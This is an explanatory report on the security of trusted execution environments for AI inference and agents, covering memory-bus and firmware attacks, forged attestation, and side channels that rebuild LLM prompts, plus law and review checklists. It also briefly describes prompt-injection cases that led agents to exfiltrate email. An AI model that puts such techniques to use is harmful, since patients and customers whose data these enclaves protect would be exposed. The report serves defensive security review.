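A hospital that sends its notes to a TEE relies on the hardware working as its maker specifies. Since September 2025, researchers have broken Intel SGX, Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP, the main processor TEEs in public clouds. Some attacks require opening the server and attaching a device, while others require only the control over host software that a cloud company's administrators already have. Chip makers have patched many of the software attacks but mostly decline to fix the physical ones.

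### TEE.fail and deterministic encryption

An interposer is a small circuit board that fits between a memory module and its slot and lets an attacker observe the data passing between them. Earlier work put the cost of such a setup at about $170,000. In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues built one for under $1,000 with second-hand equipment. They disclosed the attack in October 2025 and published it at the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy in 2026. It was the first interposer attack on server-grade DDR5, the memory in current servers. The attacker also needs control of the host's operating system, which the server's operator already has.

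The processor encrypts everything it sends to memory, but the encryption is deterministic. For a key K, a memory address a and a plaintext P, it computes

C = E(K, a, P)

with no random input, so the same value at the same address always produces the same ciphertext. Suppose the summariser keeps a flag at one address to record whether the current patient has a drug allergy. An observer would see only two ciphertexts there, say 9f3a and 41c7. Anyone who once learns that 9f3a means "yes" can read the flag from then on without the key.

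Signing software can leak its key the same way. It may read values from a small table in an order that depends on the key, so an observer who recognises each value's ciphertext can work out the key from the order. Chuang and colleagues used this weakness to extract an attestation key from an Intel machine that Intel's checks rated as fully up to date. With that key, they could sign a report with any content for a program running without protection.

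Adding a random value to each encryption would prevent the repeats, but it takes extra memory and time. The older SGX design for personal computers had stronger encryption but covered at most 512 megabytes. Intel chose weaker encryption for servers so that it could protect up to a terabyte. It has indicated that it cannot change the encryption engine in existing processors with an update. Software can reduce the repetition, though The Hacker News (2025) reports that this is likely to be expensive.

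AMD's newest server processors can hide ciphertext from the hypervisor, which stops attacks that read it through software, but a device on the memory bus can still read it. Chuang and colleagues used one to extract signing keys from a confidential virtual machine on one of these processors, even though the cryptographic library was written to avoid timing leaks.

The forged Intel reports also let the team pass NVIDIA's attestation. According to SecurityWeek, NVIDIA's confidential mode uses the processor's confidential virtual machine as its trust anchor, so breaking that virtual machine breaks the GPU's attestation too. The team presented a genuine GPU report from another computer as its own, then ran a language model application without TEE protection. A hospital whose client checked both reports would have accepted this server and sent it notes that the server's operator could read.

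### Cheaper devices and active attacks

Two related attacks appeared a month before TEE.fail and worked only on older DDR4 memory. One of them, WireTap, watched memory traffic like TEE.fail. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, an essay by a developer at the blockchain company Ritual, reports that WireTap yielded an SGX signing key in under 45 minutes.

Battering RAM interfered with memory instead of just observing it, using a module that costs under 50 euros, according to the team's university, KU Leuven. The module made two addresses point to the same memory, which gave the attacker access to protected areas. AMD had already added a startup check to counter BadRAM, an earlier version of this attack. Battering RAM avoids the check because its module behaves normally until the machine has started.

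*DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, September 2026) extended active interference to DDR5 memory. Earlier DDR5 interposers could only observe memory traffic, needed bulky equipment and slowed the memory down, which made them easier to notice. The DDRop board runs at full speed, and someone can install it in minutes. After that one visit, the attacker does everything else in software.

DDRop makes selected writes to memory disappear without the processor detecting it. The processor then reads the old data, which still decrypts correctly because the encryption does not guarantee freshness (that a value is the latest one written). Restoring Monday's disk to the refund agent exploits the same gap in disk storage.

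The researchers exploited this on TDX in two ways. The first attack works only in TDX's default memory-protection mode. They switched a running virtual machine into debug mode, with a 50% chance of success per attempt, copied its memory, and then restored its settings. Its attestation status never changed. In the second attack, which also works in the stronger mode, they started their own virtual machine and gave it the measurement of a legitimate workload.

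Forging a measurement this way would defeat the retailer's release policy, because the operator could start a key-stealing program whose report contains the approved measurement, c91f. The report would have a genuine signature, a fresh nonce, debug mode off and the program's own public key, so the key service would encrypt the payment key to that public key and the program could decrypt it.

| Attack | Hardware | Cost of equipment | What the researchers obtained | Vendors' response |
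|---|---|---|---|---|
| WireTap (2025) | Intel SGX with DDR4 | Under $1,000 | A key for signing attestation reports | Outside the threat model |
| Battering RAM (2025) | Intel and AMD servers with DDR4 | Under €50 | Data from protected memory | Outside the threat model |
| TEE.fail (2025) | Intel SGX and TDX, AMD SEV-SNP, with DDR5 | Under $1,000 | An Intel attestation key; signing keys from an AMD virtual machine | Outside the threat model; AMD plans no fix |
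| DDRop (2026) | Intel SGX and TDX, AMD SEV-SNP, with DDR5 | $159 in parts | On TDX, a running machine's memory and a forged measurement | Researchers coordinated disclosure with Intel and AMD |

### The root secret of AMD's EPYC Milan

AMD makes its attestation keys depend on the firmware version so that a flaw in old firmware does not endanger machines with new firmware. In *Insecure Despite Proven Updated*, Shen and Qin (2026) showed how to defeat this protection on Milan, the first generation of processors with SEV-SNP. The attack requires control of the host and the ability to replace the firmware stored on its motherboard, but no device attached to the machine.

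Each Milan chip contains a root secret, from which it derives a chain of values with a hash function H:

s(255) = root secret

s(i − 1) = H(s(i))

Firmware with version number v gets only a key derived from s(v). It can move down the chain to older versions by hashing, but moving up would require reversing H, which is infeasible. (The real design repeats this for three layers of firmware, each with its own version number.)

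Suppose an attacker exploits a bug in version 9 and obtains s(9). The attacker can sign reports for version 9 or earlier, but the retailer's policy requires at least version 11, so the key service rejects them. An attacker who has the root secret can start at s(255) and apply H 243 times to get s(12), the value for the retailer's current firmware. The same method works for any version, including ones AMD has not released. Requiring newer firmware therefore gives no protection against a chip whose root secret has leaked.

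To obtain the root secret, Shen and Qin first ran their own code on the chip's security processor, using a flaw that AMD had disclosed in 2021. AMD had then raised the firmware version number, which should have limited such an attacker to keys for the old version. However, the researchers found that AMD had blocked software from reading the part of the chip that stores the root secret but not from writing to it. Write access was enough to recover the secret. Other researchers had obtained it before, but only by physically tampering with the chip's power supply.

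AMD's *MilanLaunchy Firmware Loader* (2026) calls the first stage a "legacy attack" that does not work on firmware released since the 2021 fix. Shen and Qin point out that Milan does not prevent someone from reinstalling the old firmware, and the flawed startup code is built permanently into the silicon. When they reported the second stage, AMD replied that no action was necessary because it depends on the first. This reply seems weak because the key chain was meant to make running code on old firmware harmless.

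The first stage does not work on the Zen 4 and Zen 5 generations, which check the firmware again after decrypting it. Shen and Qin demonstrated the second stage only on Milan, so it is unclear whether later chips would resist it if someone found another way to run code on their security processors. Customers can refuse to use Milan chips, since AMD's certificates identify the processor family.

### Other software attacks on SEV-SNP

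The security processor on an AMD chip keeps some of its protection tables in ordinary memory and reaches them through the chip's internal interconnect. Several attacks in 2026 exploited the untrusted host's ability to configure parts of that interconnect. These attacks required only control of the host.

The Fabricked attack misdirects some of the security processor's writes during startup, leaving a protection table incomplete. The host can then read a confidential virtual machine's memory and forge its reports. The researchers confirmed the attack on Zen 5. Tom's Hardware reports that AMD has issued patches for Zen 3, Zen 4 and Zen 5 and published an advisory in April 2026.

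In *Staleus*, Schlüter and Shinde (2026) made AMD's security processor use outdated data. This let the host turn on debug mode for a production virtual machine that had passed attestation, then read and change its memory. The attack worked every time on both the Zen 4 and Zen 5 processors they tested. AMD accepted that the attack was within the threat model and issued an advisory.

*Mior* (September 2026) describes another interconnect attack. The attack diverts the security processor's memory accesses to a device that the attacker controls, so startup checks pass even though the protections were never set up. The host can then read and alter memory or forge valid reports.

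*SKYFALL*, which appeared in November, lets privileged software recover values that a confidential virtual machine has left in the processor's innermost cache, where memory encryption does not apply. AMD assigned it the identifier CVE-2026-40671. Another attack, StackWarp, can corrupt data or redirect a program inside a confidential virtual machine, according to Shen and Qin. SecurityWeek reports that AMD rated StackWarp as low severity and had patched it in July 2025.

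A host can also attack a virtual machine through input that nobody measures. When the virtual machine starts, the host gives it tables describing the hardware, and these can include small programs that the virtual machine's kernel runs. An attack called BadAML uses these programs to reach private memory, even if the firmware and kernel are correct. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* warns that Google publishes no signed reference values for the tables, so a customer may be unable to tell whether someone has altered them.

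Firmware patches for such flaws help the retailer only if its release policy requires the patched version.

### Side channels and language models

The host schedules a confidential virtual machine and shares caches with it, which helps the host exploit side channels. Hornetz, Yavarzadeh and colleagues (2026) showed with TDXRay that such attacks can reveal the text of a prompt.

The leak occurs when the server splits the prompt into tokens. The software looks up each token's number in a table in memory, and the place it reads depends on the word. The host can make the virtual machine's memory pages temporarily unavailable and see which one the machine tries to read, then use the cache to narrow the location to a 64-byte block. Because the table's layout is public, the host can work out the sequence of words from the places read.

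Hornetz and colleagues reconstructed prompts to Llama 3.2 and Gemma 3 this way, and all three generations of Intel server processor they tested were vulnerable. A confidential GPU does not help, because the processor splits the text, including the hospital's notes, before the GPU receives it. A larger model would not help either if its software splits text the same way, since the attack does not depend on the model's size.

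Intel excludes such side channels from its threat model. AMD similarly describes the techniques in *TDXRay* as known and out of scope for SEV-SNP, and advises developers to use algorithms whose timing does not depend on the data. In November 2025, the researchers notified Intel and companies that rely on confidential computing for private inference, including Apple, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI.

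The inference provider can fix the software. Hornetz and colleagues built a version of the lookup that accesses memory in the same pattern whatever the text. It handled Llama 3.2's full vocabulary of 128,000 tokens and added little delay compared with the time the model takes. They also suggest monitoring for the attack from inside the virtual machine, because it causes unusually many page faults and cache misses. Converting the notes to tokens on the hospital's own computers should also avoid this leak, if the server accepts tokens.

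Network traffic is easier to observe than a cache. Encryption hides the contents of a packet but not its size or timing. If the server sends a summary one token at a time, an observer can estimate the length of each word from the packet sizes, which may be enough to guess a common phrase. To prevent this, the server can send the whole summary at once, padded to a standard length. A doctor would then wait longer for the first word, but the delay seems acceptable for a short summary.

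### The dispute over physical attacks

Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) states that Intel still considers physical interposers out of scope. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) states that AMD plans no fix for the same reason. Both companies' documentation already excluded such attacks before the TEE.fail attack appeared.

Schneier finds this unsatisfactory because he thinks TEEs exist precisely to stop attackers who can reach the machine. De Meulemeester and colleagues similarly argue that confidential computing is meant to protect data even from the cloud provider, whose staff can reach the machines. They also mention contractors, tampering during delivery, and governments that compel a company to give them access.

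Asad and colleagues take the opposite view, that the attacks "confirm rather than refute" the decision to leave physical attacks out of scope. A customer can reasonably trust a cloud company to guard its buildings but not to run the hypervisor, because the two roles expose the customer to different people. An intruder in another country who steals an administrator's login can take over a hypervisor but cannot attach a circuit board to the server. A TEE can stop that intruder but offers little protection against the company as a whole.

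The vendors' position therefore seems reasonable as engineering, but some services market TEEs as removing any need to trust the operator. Chuang and colleagues found many applications built for that purpose on hardware whose makers assume a trustworthy host. The hardware is designed to stop a service's administrators from reading a hospital's notes from the hypervisor, but it does not by itself justify telling the hospital "we cannot read your notes."

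AMD has also begun to address some physical attacks that it calls out of scope. Besides adding the startup check against BadRAM, it released mitigations in December 2025 for an attack on the security processor that requires physical access, described in AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution*. The attestation report shows whether a machine has these mitigations, so customers can require them even though AMD does not promise protection against such attacks.

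### Large clouds, small hosts and open networks

A physical attack on a large cloud company's servers needs only cheap equipment but is hard to carry out. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* describes Google's data centres as having armed guards, biometric access control and constant surveillance, and Amazon's and Microsoft's as comparable. An attacker would have to bring in a device, find the right server among thousands and open it without being questioned. In October 2025, The Hacker News reported no evidence that anyone had used TEE.fail outside research. This physical security is probably good enough for most hospitals.

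The essay quotes Dionna Glaze, who worked on firmware verification at Google, as rejecting the idea of removing the host from the trust boundary. In her view, the purpose is "making compelled disclosure of customer data technically too expensive". This promise is more modest than the usual marketing, and it depends on the government involved, because a government that controls the data centre can order the company to let it in.

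A small hosting company usually has fewer guards and fewer people to notice something wrong. One technician may have keys to every rack and also administer the hypervisors, so the company's two roles are no longer separate. A TEE still protects against remote intruders and other customers. If the hospital worries about the hosting company's own staff, it should ask who can open the servers and whether anyone would notice if they did.

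In a permissionless network, anybody can join with their own machine if it passes attestation. Several blockchain projects work this way, and some rent out machines for AI. An attacker can therefore use their own server and work on it at home for as long as necessary. Chuang and colleagues extracted a key directly from the SGX enclave of one such network, Secret, and used it to obtain the master key that protects all the network's private data.

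Adding operators makes the secrecy problem worse. If n operators all hold the same secret and each has an independent probability p of leaking it, the probability that it leaks is

1 − (1 − p)^n

If each of 50 operators independently has a 1% chance of exposing the data, the chance that at least one does is about 39%. If all 50 run the same calculation, however, one honest operator is enough to reveal that another has returned a false result. An open network may therefore suit a public computation that must be correct, but it is a poor place for patient notes or a payment key. The WireTap paper advises networks not to trust arbitrary newcomers. According to the essay, every network that publicly responded to these attacks either already had controls beyond attestation or added them.

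### Location checks and lists of approved chips

An attacker with a stolen attestation key can endanger customers of a well-guarded cloud without entering its data centre. The attacker can extract the key from a server at home, use it to forge a report, and divert the hospital's connection to an unprotected machine. SC Media reports that the flaw allowing such diversions, CVE-2026-33697, is rated high severity and also affects Contrast, a confidential computing product from Edgeless Systems.

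A location check requires evidence that the machine is in a particular company's data centre. The large clouds differ in the evidence they offer, according to *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*. AWS signs the attestation for Nitro Enclaves itself, so a valid attestation always comes from AWS. Azure's confidential virtual machines have a certificate that leads back to Microsoft. Google's ordinary confidential virtual machines had no equivalent signature when the essay appeared, although Google was reportedly working on one. Google's Confidential Space service does issue signed tokens.

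Small hosts have had nothing similar. According to the essay, a TDX report from a server at OVH, a European host, looks the same as one from a server in an attacker's garage. Intel has designed a remedy called Platform Ownership Endorsement, in which the hosting company signs a statement that it controls a particular processor. If someone may have stolen the processor's key, a factory reset gives the processor a new identity and invalidates the old statement. Intel had not yet released the tools, and no one had announced an equivalent for AMD. Another project, Proof of Cloud, sends people to confirm where each machine is. This doesn't require the host's signature, but it is slow for large numbers of servers.

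The hospital or its supplier can keep a list of approved chips and accept only specific processors that it knows to be in secure buildings. Apple does this on a large scale for the Google Cloud machines in its service. A forged report then fails unless the attacker has the key of a listed chip, so buying a second-hand Milan server would not help. The list takes work to maintain because cloud providers replace hardware and move workloads between machines, and some hide the identity of individual chips. A location check is probably enough for the retailer, which runs one small agent, but a supplier serving many hospitals can justify keeping a list.

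Both methods depend on the hosting company being honest about where its machines are, so they cannot protect a hospital from that company. They also do not detect tampering with an approved machine. If a technician installs a DDRop board in one, the machine's identity and location stay the same, so the hospital's client would still accept it.

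## What health, finance and data protection rules require

Of the main US and EU rules that could apply to the hospital or the retailer, only the EU's rules for financial firms mention encrypting data in use, and they allow alternatives. Health and data protection laws require the hospital to choose security measures that suit the risk. A TEE may be a good choice under those laws, but none of them requires one.

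| Rule | Who must comply | Relevant requirement | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| HIPAA Security Rule | US hospitals, health insurers and their contractors | Encrypt health data where reasonable and appropriate | In force |
| Proposed HIPAA revision | The same | Encrypt data at rest and in transit, with limited exceptions | Final action projected for July 2027 |
| GDPR, Article 32 | Organisations that handle personal data under EU law | Security appropriate to the risk | In force |
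| DORA's delegated regulation | EU financial firms | Encrypt data in use where necessary, or protect it another way | In force |
| EU AI Act, Article 15 | Providers of high-risk AI systems | Cybersecurity appropriate to the risk | Applies from December 2027 or August 2028 |

### The HIPAA Security Rule

The Security Rule implements HIPAA, the US health privacy law, for electronic records. The Code of Federal Regulations (2020) lists a mechanism to encrypt and decrypt health information as "addressable", without distinguishing data at rest from data in use. The US Department of Health and Human Services, which enforces the rule, explains in *Is the use of encryption mandatory in the Security Rule?* that an organisation must implement an addressable measure if its risk assessment finds the measure reasonable and appropriate, and can otherwise use a comparable safeguard. A hospital could therefore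 run its summariser without a TEE and still comply, but its risk assessment would have to justify the choice.

In January 2025, HHS proposed a stricter HIPAA Security Rule that would require encryption at rest and in transit, with limited exceptions (National Law Review, *HHS Announces Notice of Proposed Rulemaking to Update the HIPAA Security Rule*, 2025). The government has since reclassified the proposal as a "long-term action" and moved the projected date for final action from May 2026 to July 2027 (McDermott, *Final action on HIPAA Security Rule modifications now projected for July 2027*, 2026). That date could move again, and the current rule applies in the meantime.

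### The GDPR and what regulators think of TEEs

The GDPR, the EU's data protection law, distinguishes a controller, which decides why and how to use personal data, from a processor, which handles the data on the controller's behalf. Article 32 requires both to take security measures appropriate to the risk, taking into account the state of the art. It doesn't prescribe a technology for protecting data in use.

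The Swedish data protection authority, IMY, examined TEEs in a project with the truck maker Volvo. Volvo plans to send video from its trucks' cameras to TEEs run by a mobile network operator, because the trucks lack the computing power to process it all. IMY's *Trusted execution environments for connected vehicles* (2026) concludes that a TEE can strengthen a controller's security but does not guarantee compliance. Faulty application code, poor configuration or an unclear division of responsibilities can undermine the protection.

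German regulators are more sceptical. The Datenschutzkonferenz's *Confidential Cloud Computing* (2025), a resolution by the country's federal and state data protection authorities, recommends the technology as an extra defence against other customers and individual insiders. But it advises customers to assume that the cloud operator can access the data. The authorities reject the advertising claim that control passes entirely to the customer. They also warn that suppliers use the term "confidential computing" both for encrypting memory and for merely restricting access to it.

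The European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees the EU's own institutions, is more positive. Its *TechSonar* report for 2025–2026 describes confidential computing as particularly valuable for health care and finance, and predicts that it will become as common as encryption at rest and in transit. This forecast imposes no requirement, but if it comes true, a hospital may find it harder to argue that a service without a TEE reflects the state of the art.

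### DORA and data in use

The Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has applied to EU financial firms since January 2025. The detailed rules are in the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/1774* (2024). Article 6 requires each firm to have an encryption policy with rules for encrypting data in use where necessary. If a firm cannot encrypt data in use, it must process the data in a "separated and protected environment" or take equivalent measures.

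DORA therefore requires data in use to be protected, but it does not require a TEE. A TEE seems to fit the text well because it encrypts memory and separates the workload from the host. The EU's insurance and pensions supervisor has not elaborated on this requirement. When a software supplier asked in December 2025 whether DORA requires encryption of data in use, the supervisor rejected the question because Article 6 already covers the point clearly (EIOPA's *3476* (2025)).

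German banks and insurers want to be allowed to use other methods. In their *Position paper on the implementation of DORA's Encryption in Use requirement* (2025), they argue that the requirement would hinder their use of AI and that hardware security modules already provide a separated and protected environment. The second argument holds for payment keys, but not for an insurer that wants a language model to summarise claims, because a hardware security module cannot run the model.

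DORA does not apply to the hospital or the retailer. It would apply to a health insurer that used the same summariser, and to an EU payment provider that the refund agent calls. The payment provider could then impose security conditions on the retailer by contract. In the UK, the Prudential Regulation Authority's supervisory statement on outsourcing refers to robust controls for data in memory, according to Canonical's *Confidential computing and the new regulatory focus on data in use*. The statement sets out what the regulator expects of firms and is not a statute.

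### The EU AI Act

Article 15 of the AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to have an appropriate level of cybersecurity, including protection against attacks on their training data, inputs and confidentiality. It does not mention TEEs. A TEE could help a provider meet the confidentiality requirement, but would not stop poisoned training data or a malicious prompt.

These duties do not apply yet. Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* (2026) reports that an amending regulation entered into force on 27 July 2026. According to ComplexDiscovery (2026), the regulation postponed the duties to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, and to 2 August 2028 for high-risk AI in regulated products. The later date probably applies if the summariser counts as part of a regulated medical device. A tool that only shortens notes for a doctor might not be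 high-risk, so the hospital should ask the supplier how it classified the product.

The Act separately requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to protect the models and the infrastructure they run on. The EU's AI Office has been able to enforce that duty since August 2026. The duty concerns theft of the model and does not cover the privacy of data the model processes, such as a hospital's notes.

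### Whether a provider that cannot read the notes is still responsible

Under HIPAA, a contractor that handles health information for a hospital is a business associate, with legal duties of its own. HHS states that this includes a cloud company that stores only encrypted records and has no key. The guidance mainly concerns storage, but the case for applying it is, if anything, stronger when the company's machines decrypt and summarise patient notes. The hospital therefore needs a business associate agreement with the cloud company even if the TEE works perfectly.

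Under the GDPR, the provider of a commercial TEE service is usually a processor. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national authorities, takes the same view of companies that host encrypted data. IMY nevertheless found that Volvo's mobile operator might be neither a controller nor a processor, for these reasons:

- Volvo controls the attestation, the keys and the choice of software.
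- Each TEE exists only while it is needed and leaves no data to return or delete.
- The operator supplies only computing capacity and has no way to see the data, even for support.
- The operator could not carry out a processor's usual duties, such as helping people exercise their rights.

IMY's assessment depends on how the service works in practice, but the service was not yet running when IMY published it. Volvo must also be able to show that the measures keep the operator out. Physical attacks such as DDRop make this harder, because the operator has access to the machines. An attacker may be able to exploit a bug in approved code without changing the measurement, so IMY's comparison of a TEE to a safe that destroys its contents at the slightest deviation is too optimistic for many systems.

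The hospital's supplier chooses the inference software, updates it and answers support calls, so it is almost certainly a processor, in which case Article 28 requires a contract with it. The hospital would be closer to Volvo's position if it rented a bare confidential virtual machine and ran the summariser, the verifier and the key service itself. Even then, a data processing agreement with the cloud company seems sensible, because it costs little and a regulator might not accept the hospital's reading of the law.

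### Sending notes abroad

When a European hospital sends patient notes to a country whose laws don't protect them adequately, it may need extra safeguards against access by that country's authorities. Under the European Data Protection Board's draft recommendations on transfers (2020), using a backup service can be acceptable if the exporter encrypts the data in advance and keeps control of the keys. But the Board found no effective measure for a cloud provider that needs the data unencrypted, as JD Supra's *EDPB Adopts Measures on Post-Schrems II* reports. The final 2021 version kept both examples.

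A TEE falls between the two because the summariser needs plaintext, but the company that runs the server is not supposed to see it. None of the Board's examples covers this arrangement. The European Data Protection Supervisor writes that confidential computing can "facilitate compliance" with the transfer rules, but doesn't explain when it would be enough.

The Datenschutzkonferenz, the body of German data protection authorities, warns that a TEE does not have the promised effect if the cloud operator has to give a third party physical access to the hardware, or hand over or replace its keys or certificates. A foreign government could order the operator to do any of these things. Transfer law is concerned with this kind of adversary, against which TEEs are weakest, so a hospital shouldn't rely on a TEE as its only safeguard. Using an endpoint in the EU avoids the transfer, but a foreign parent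 company may still receive orders from its own government.

### Breach notice

US law requires a hospital to notify patients when someone gains unauthorised access to their "unsecured" health information. The hospital is exempt if it encrypted the information by an approved method and the key is safe. HHS's *Guidance Specifying the Technologies and Methodologies That Render Protected Health Information Unusable* (2009) gives an exhaustive list of approved methods, but describes data in use as a "possible exception" to what these methods can secure. HHS asked the public for suggestions, but its current guidance still names valid encryption processes only for data at rest and in motion.

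Suppose an intruder takes over the host of the hospital's endpoint. The legal result depends on what the intruder obtains:

- **Readable notes.** If the intruder turns on debug mode and copies 3,000 notes, the hospital must notify the patients without unreasonable delay and within 60 days of discovering the breach. It must also notify HHS and, if more than 500 residents of a state are affected, the news media there.
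- **Encrypted memory.** If the intruder gets only ciphertext, the exemption is uncertain. HHS's *Breach Notification for Unsecured Protected Health Information* (2009) lists "memory" among its examples of data at rest, so the hospital could argue that encrypted memory qualifies. But the approved standard concerns storage devices. HHS also advises keeping decryption keys on a separate device or at a separate location, whereas a TEE's memory key is in the same server. The hospital could still argue that stealing ciphertext did not compromise the patients' privacy.
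- **Memory behind access controls only.** HHS refused to add access controls to the list, because the information may be readable once someone gets past them. A "confidential" product that isolates memory without encrypting it therefore does not qualify.

The cloud company must tell the hospital about a breach and identify the patients affected. If the company cannot read the notes, it cannot identify those patients, so the hospital should keep its own record of whose notes it sent, when, and to which machine. Under the GDPR, the hospital normally has 72 hours after learning of a breach to notify the authority, which leaves little time to reconstruct such a record.

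### Patients' rights, retention and continuity

Patients can ask to see and correct their records. HHS requires the business associate agreement to describe how a provider that cannot view the data will support these rights. For example, the provider can make the records available while the hospital makes the corrections. The hospital can simplify this by storing the notes and summaries only in its own record system, not on the endpoint. If a doctor relies on a summary and files it, the patient can request that summary too.

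A processor must delete or return personal data at the end of the service, as the hospital instructs. The contract should cover logs, prompt caches and backups as well as the notes. It should also set a retention period for metadata, such as the times of requests.

Encryption doesn't keep a service running or prevent malware from corrupting its data. HHS therefore requires even a provider without the decryption key to protect its administrative tools and consider what an intruder could do with them. The provider and the hospital should write down who handles each safeguard. If the hospital agrees to control user logins and doesn't, HHS will take that into account when it investigates.

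### Attestation records as audit evidence

The GDPR requires controllers to be able to demonstrate compliance. IMY considers attestation useful for this because it provides technical evidence, whereas customers of an ordinary cloud service rely largely on contracts and the provider's assurances. The German authorities want customers to document their conclusions about the technology and any additional measures they take.

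| Auditor's question | What attestation records can show | What else the hospital needs |
|---|---|---|
| Which code handled the notes? | The measurement of the software loaded | The approved release and a review of what it does |
| On what platform? | The type of chip, firmware version and debug status | Evidence of the machine's location and physical security |
| When? | That the chip signed the report after the verifier sent its nonce | The verifier's dated log, and connection logs that link the notes to the report |
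| Did the server delete the notes? | That the approved software was loaded | A review of its deletion code, logs and caches |
| Was the purpose lawful? | Nothing | The legal basis, contracts and notices to patients |
| Was the summary accurate? | Nothing | Clinical tests and doctors' corrections |
| Did patients consent, where the law requires it? | Nothing | Consent records |

The hospital should save the full signed report, the nonce, the certificates, the verifier's decision and the policy in force at the time, so that an auditor can repeat the attestation check a year later. A log line that reads "attestation passed" does not contain enough information for this. The auditor should also ask who ran the verifier, since IMY points out that cloud providers commonly issue the attestations for their own infrastructure.

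When a chip maker announces a flaw, the hospital can also search its saved reports for the affected firmware version to find the days it sent notes to vulnerable machines. This doesn't show whether anyone exploited the flaw, but it narrows the investigation. If the flaw allowed attackers to forge reports, the saved reports could be false, and the hospital would need other evidence, such as the cloud company's records of which machines it was running.

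## What an architecture review should check

In an architecture review, people who did not build a system examine its design before launch and can stop it from launching. If the design includes a TEE, they should first ask whether the system needs one, because a TEE adds cost and doesn't address many of the ways an agent can fail.

### Deciding whether to use a TEE

Reviewers can ask the team to write one sentence that names the adversary, the secret and the harm. The retailer might write: "An administrator at the hosting company copies the payment key from memory and sends refunds to accomplices." A TEE suits this threat because the adversary controls the host and the key has to be readable there. The retailer needs narrower permissions if the threat is a customer who hides instructions in a complaint, and a new key if it is a former employee who still has the current one.

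In each of these cases, a simpler change would do more than a TEE:

| Case | Simpler change | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| An agent answers delivery questions with a key that can also issue refunds | Give it a read-only key | Neither a thief nor an injected instruction can move money |
| An agent drafts refunds and an employee sends them | Keep the payment key in the employee's software | The agent has no payment credential to steal |
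| An agent reads private email and public web pages in one session | Separate the two tasks | Text on a web page cannot direct the agent to the email |
| An agent runs commands that a model writes | Run them in a sandbox without credentials | A malicious command finds no keys |
| A retailer sorts complaints by topic | Remove names and addresses first | The model's host receives much less private data |

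In testing, Trail of Bits identified four prompt injection techniques that could make Perplexity's Comet browser assistant send out private Gmail data. A TEE would not have helped here or against EchoLeak. Forough and colleagues cite tests in which more than 75% of malicious shell commands succeeded against agents without runtime isolation.

Removing permissions can make an injection almost harmless. The model that summarises WhatsApp messages has no access to sensitive functions, so *Security and Privacy Assessment* (Bakos Lang, Bottinelli et al., 2025) concluded that an injection could at most produce an incorrect summary. This slightly understates the risk, because its findings include an injection that could leak a conversation to another participant. Meta has fixed that flaw.

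If the agent must keep a credential, the team can estimate the harm that remains after narrowing it:

maximum loss = daily limit × number of days on which the thief can use the key

Suppose the payment provider itself limits refunds to $2,000 a day and the retailer cancels a stolen key on the third day. The retailer loses at most $6,000, so it might do better to improve its alerts than to build a TEE. The hospital can't set a similar limit on the harm from a leak of its notes.

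### Thirteen checks

The checks start with the boundary because even perfect attestation does little to protect a secret that is also in a log file. For most checks, the best evidence is a test in which the system refuses something it should refuse, since a diagram shows only how its author believes the system works.

| Check | Question | Evidence to ask for | Finding that blocks launch |
|---|---|---|---|
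| Boundary | Where does the secret exist as plaintext? | One request traced from end to end, with every disk, network connection and outside service | A readable copy outside the TEE that nobody has approved |
| Late loading | What does the workload read after measurement? | A list of settings, packages, prompts and models, each with a hash or a strict format | An unmeasured input that can change the code or the destination |
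| Control | Who can change the code, the reference values or the release policy? | Permissions exported from each system, and a record of recent changes | One person or one login can change any of them alone |
| Debug access | Can a workload in debug mode get the secret? | A refused request from a debug copy | The debug copy gets the production secret |
| Firmware | What is the minimum version, and who vouches for it? | A refused report from an older version | The verifier accepts a version with a known serious flaw |
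| Freshness and binding | Can someone reuse or relay a report? | A refused replay and a refused relay | Either one succeeds |
| Client verification | Who checks the attestation before the secret leaves? | The client's code, and a refused connection to the wrong measurement | The client relies on the provider's word |
| GPU | Which GPUs handle plaintext? | A GPU report tied to the processor's report | Plaintext reaches an unverified GPU |
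| Failure | What happens when a check fails or times out? | Tests with a wrong hash and with the verifier switched off | The workload starts anyway, or the client uses an unprotected server |
| Logs and support | Can staff read the secret while fixing a fault? | A search of logs and crash dumps for a planted marker | The marker appears outside the TEE |
| Custody | Who can touch the machine? | A list of approved chips or signed evidence of location, and building access records | A chip in an attacker's home would pass |
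| Revocation | How quickly can the team cut off a bad version or a stolen key? | A timed drill | A retired version still gets the secret, or nobody has tried |
| Agent limits | What can the agent do with the secret? | Refused requests that exceed a limit, lack approval or name a new destination | Only the prompt enforces a limit |

A team can skip the GPU check if no plaintext reaches a GPU, and it can skip the check on agent limits if the model has no tools or credentials.

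### Faults that auditors found in one service

Two security companies audited Meta's Private Processing, which runs the WhatsApp summaries, in the first half of 2025. Bakos Lang and colleagues at NCC Group reported 21 findings after 115 person-days of work. In *Meta WhatsApp Private Processing*, Hess, Hussain and colleagues (2025) reported 28 findings, eight of which they rated high severity, after 12 engineer-weeks of work for Trail of Bits.

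**Late loading.** In Meta's system, the host gave the confidential virtual machine a disk of settings that the measurement did not cover. Hess and colleagues showed that an insider could add the setting LD_PRELOAD, which makes Linux load an extra library before a program starts. If the insider disguised the library as one of the files the startup script expected, it would run with full privileges and the attestation would still be valid. Meta now accepts only listed setting names, with values of up to 50 harmless characters.

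Hashing a file's contents is not always enough either. Meta's hash for a folder of models or prompts covered the files' contents but not their names. An insider could therefore rename the files so that the software read a file it had previously ignored as a model, and the hash would not change as long as the files stayed in the same order. Meta has not added the names to the hash, but it has made it harder for a model file to run code.

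An architecture review should check the virtual machine's boundary, including its network cards and disks. Bakos Lang and colleagues found that the virtual machine they examined automatically activated any network card the hypervisor offered it. Malicious code inside could have used such a card to send messages out. Trail of Bits has disclosed flaws that let someone with access to the disk extract or change data in confidential computing systems that use LUKS2, a common disk encryption format.

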